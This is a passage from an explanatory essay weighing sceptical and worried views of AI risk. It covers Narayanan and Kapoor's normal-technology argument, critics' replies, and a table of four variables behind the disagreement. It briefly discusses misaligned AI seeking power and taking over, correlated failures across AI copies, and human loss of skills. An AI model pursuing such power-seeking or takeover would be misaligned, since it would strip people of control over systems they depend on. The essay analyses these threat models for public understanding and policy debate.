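In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that ordinary institutions can handle most of these failures. They predict that companies will keep people in control of AI mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Where companies can pass the cost of accidents on to others, regulation can make them pay, as it did with steamboats, meatpacking and aviation.

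Narayanan and Kapoor's main example from AI is self-driving cars. Waymo, which was cautious, became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the companies' safety records helped cause these results. Four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible because crashes are public and easy to trace to a company.

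They acknowledge that social media has gone differently. Its recommendation systems may have done a lot of harm, but researchers still disagree about how much, and regulators have been slow to act. By their own account, correction works best when people can see the harm and trace it to a product. Pricing software at petrol stations doesn't meet these conditions, since customers may not know it exists.

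Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had an estimated 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nobody can measure the future of AI so directly, but the comparison gives a good reason to prefer more research to confident predictions in either direction.

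They allow some important exceptions. An AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and its maker's later bankruptcy would do little to make up for the harm. Because all the devices would share the same fault, their remedy is to avoid such concentration in the first place. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument does not cover the flash war. In slides about the same work, Narayanan sums up society's readiness for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

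In 2026 the two published a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, on the disadvantages of extraordinary measures. They argue that improving ordinary policy is hard but would help with every future technology.

Sceptics can also point to inconsistency in AI systems' goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who defend the argument that misaligned AI could take over, concede that systems without coherent or open-ended goals may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking, though they add that nobody has yet confirmed this in complex environments. If they are right, incoherence lowers the risk of a deliberate takeover but does not prevent a flash war or a shared fault.

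### Replies to the sceptics

Some critics doubt that institutions will have enough time. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of progress is strictly limited, and that people can control AI adequately without giving it the right goals. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated this. They wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but that regulators might be too late if that changed.

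Correction also depends on people finding out about failures. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that companies could leave serious incidents unreported because of limitations in the European reporting rules. It cites two incidents that became known only after a delay: one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and another in June involving a breach of an Australian government health portal.

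In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says the most likely dangerous future is one in which very few people understand the most important fields. A report of a failure would be of limited use if hardly anyone could tell what it meant. In his 2019 post, he also points out that if people fix every small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to prepare for a large one.

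### What the disagreement depends on

Most of the disagreement comes down to four variables.

| Variable | Grounds for less worry | Grounds for more worry |
|---|---|---|
| Authority people hand over | Badly controlled AI costs its owners money | Companies and armies that keep people in charge may lose to those that don't |
| Speed | Slow adoption gives regulators time to respond | A fast failure may be over before anyone can intervene |
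| Similarity of systems | Different systems fail at different times | Copies can fail together after years without trouble |
| Whether people can undo the harm | Most accidents are local, and people can repair them | People may lose the skills and bargaining power they would need |

These variables affect one another. People can safely hand over a lot of authority if they can take it back, and a shared fault is much less dangerous if it develops slowly enough for someone to switch off most of the copies. Critch similarly argues that a slow war gives peacemakers more chances to intervene. He adds that slowness does not guarantee safety, because two countries could reluctantly keep building deadlier robots until no one was left.

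People may also become less able to undo harm before AI has replaced anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon make worthless. If students stop training as air-traffic controllers because they expect the job to disappear, fewer people will be able to take over when the automated system fails, even if that system arrives ten years late.

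Both sides want better measurements of how much society relies on AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is important to track how quickly people adopt new AI applications. Kulveit and colleagues would measure the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision.
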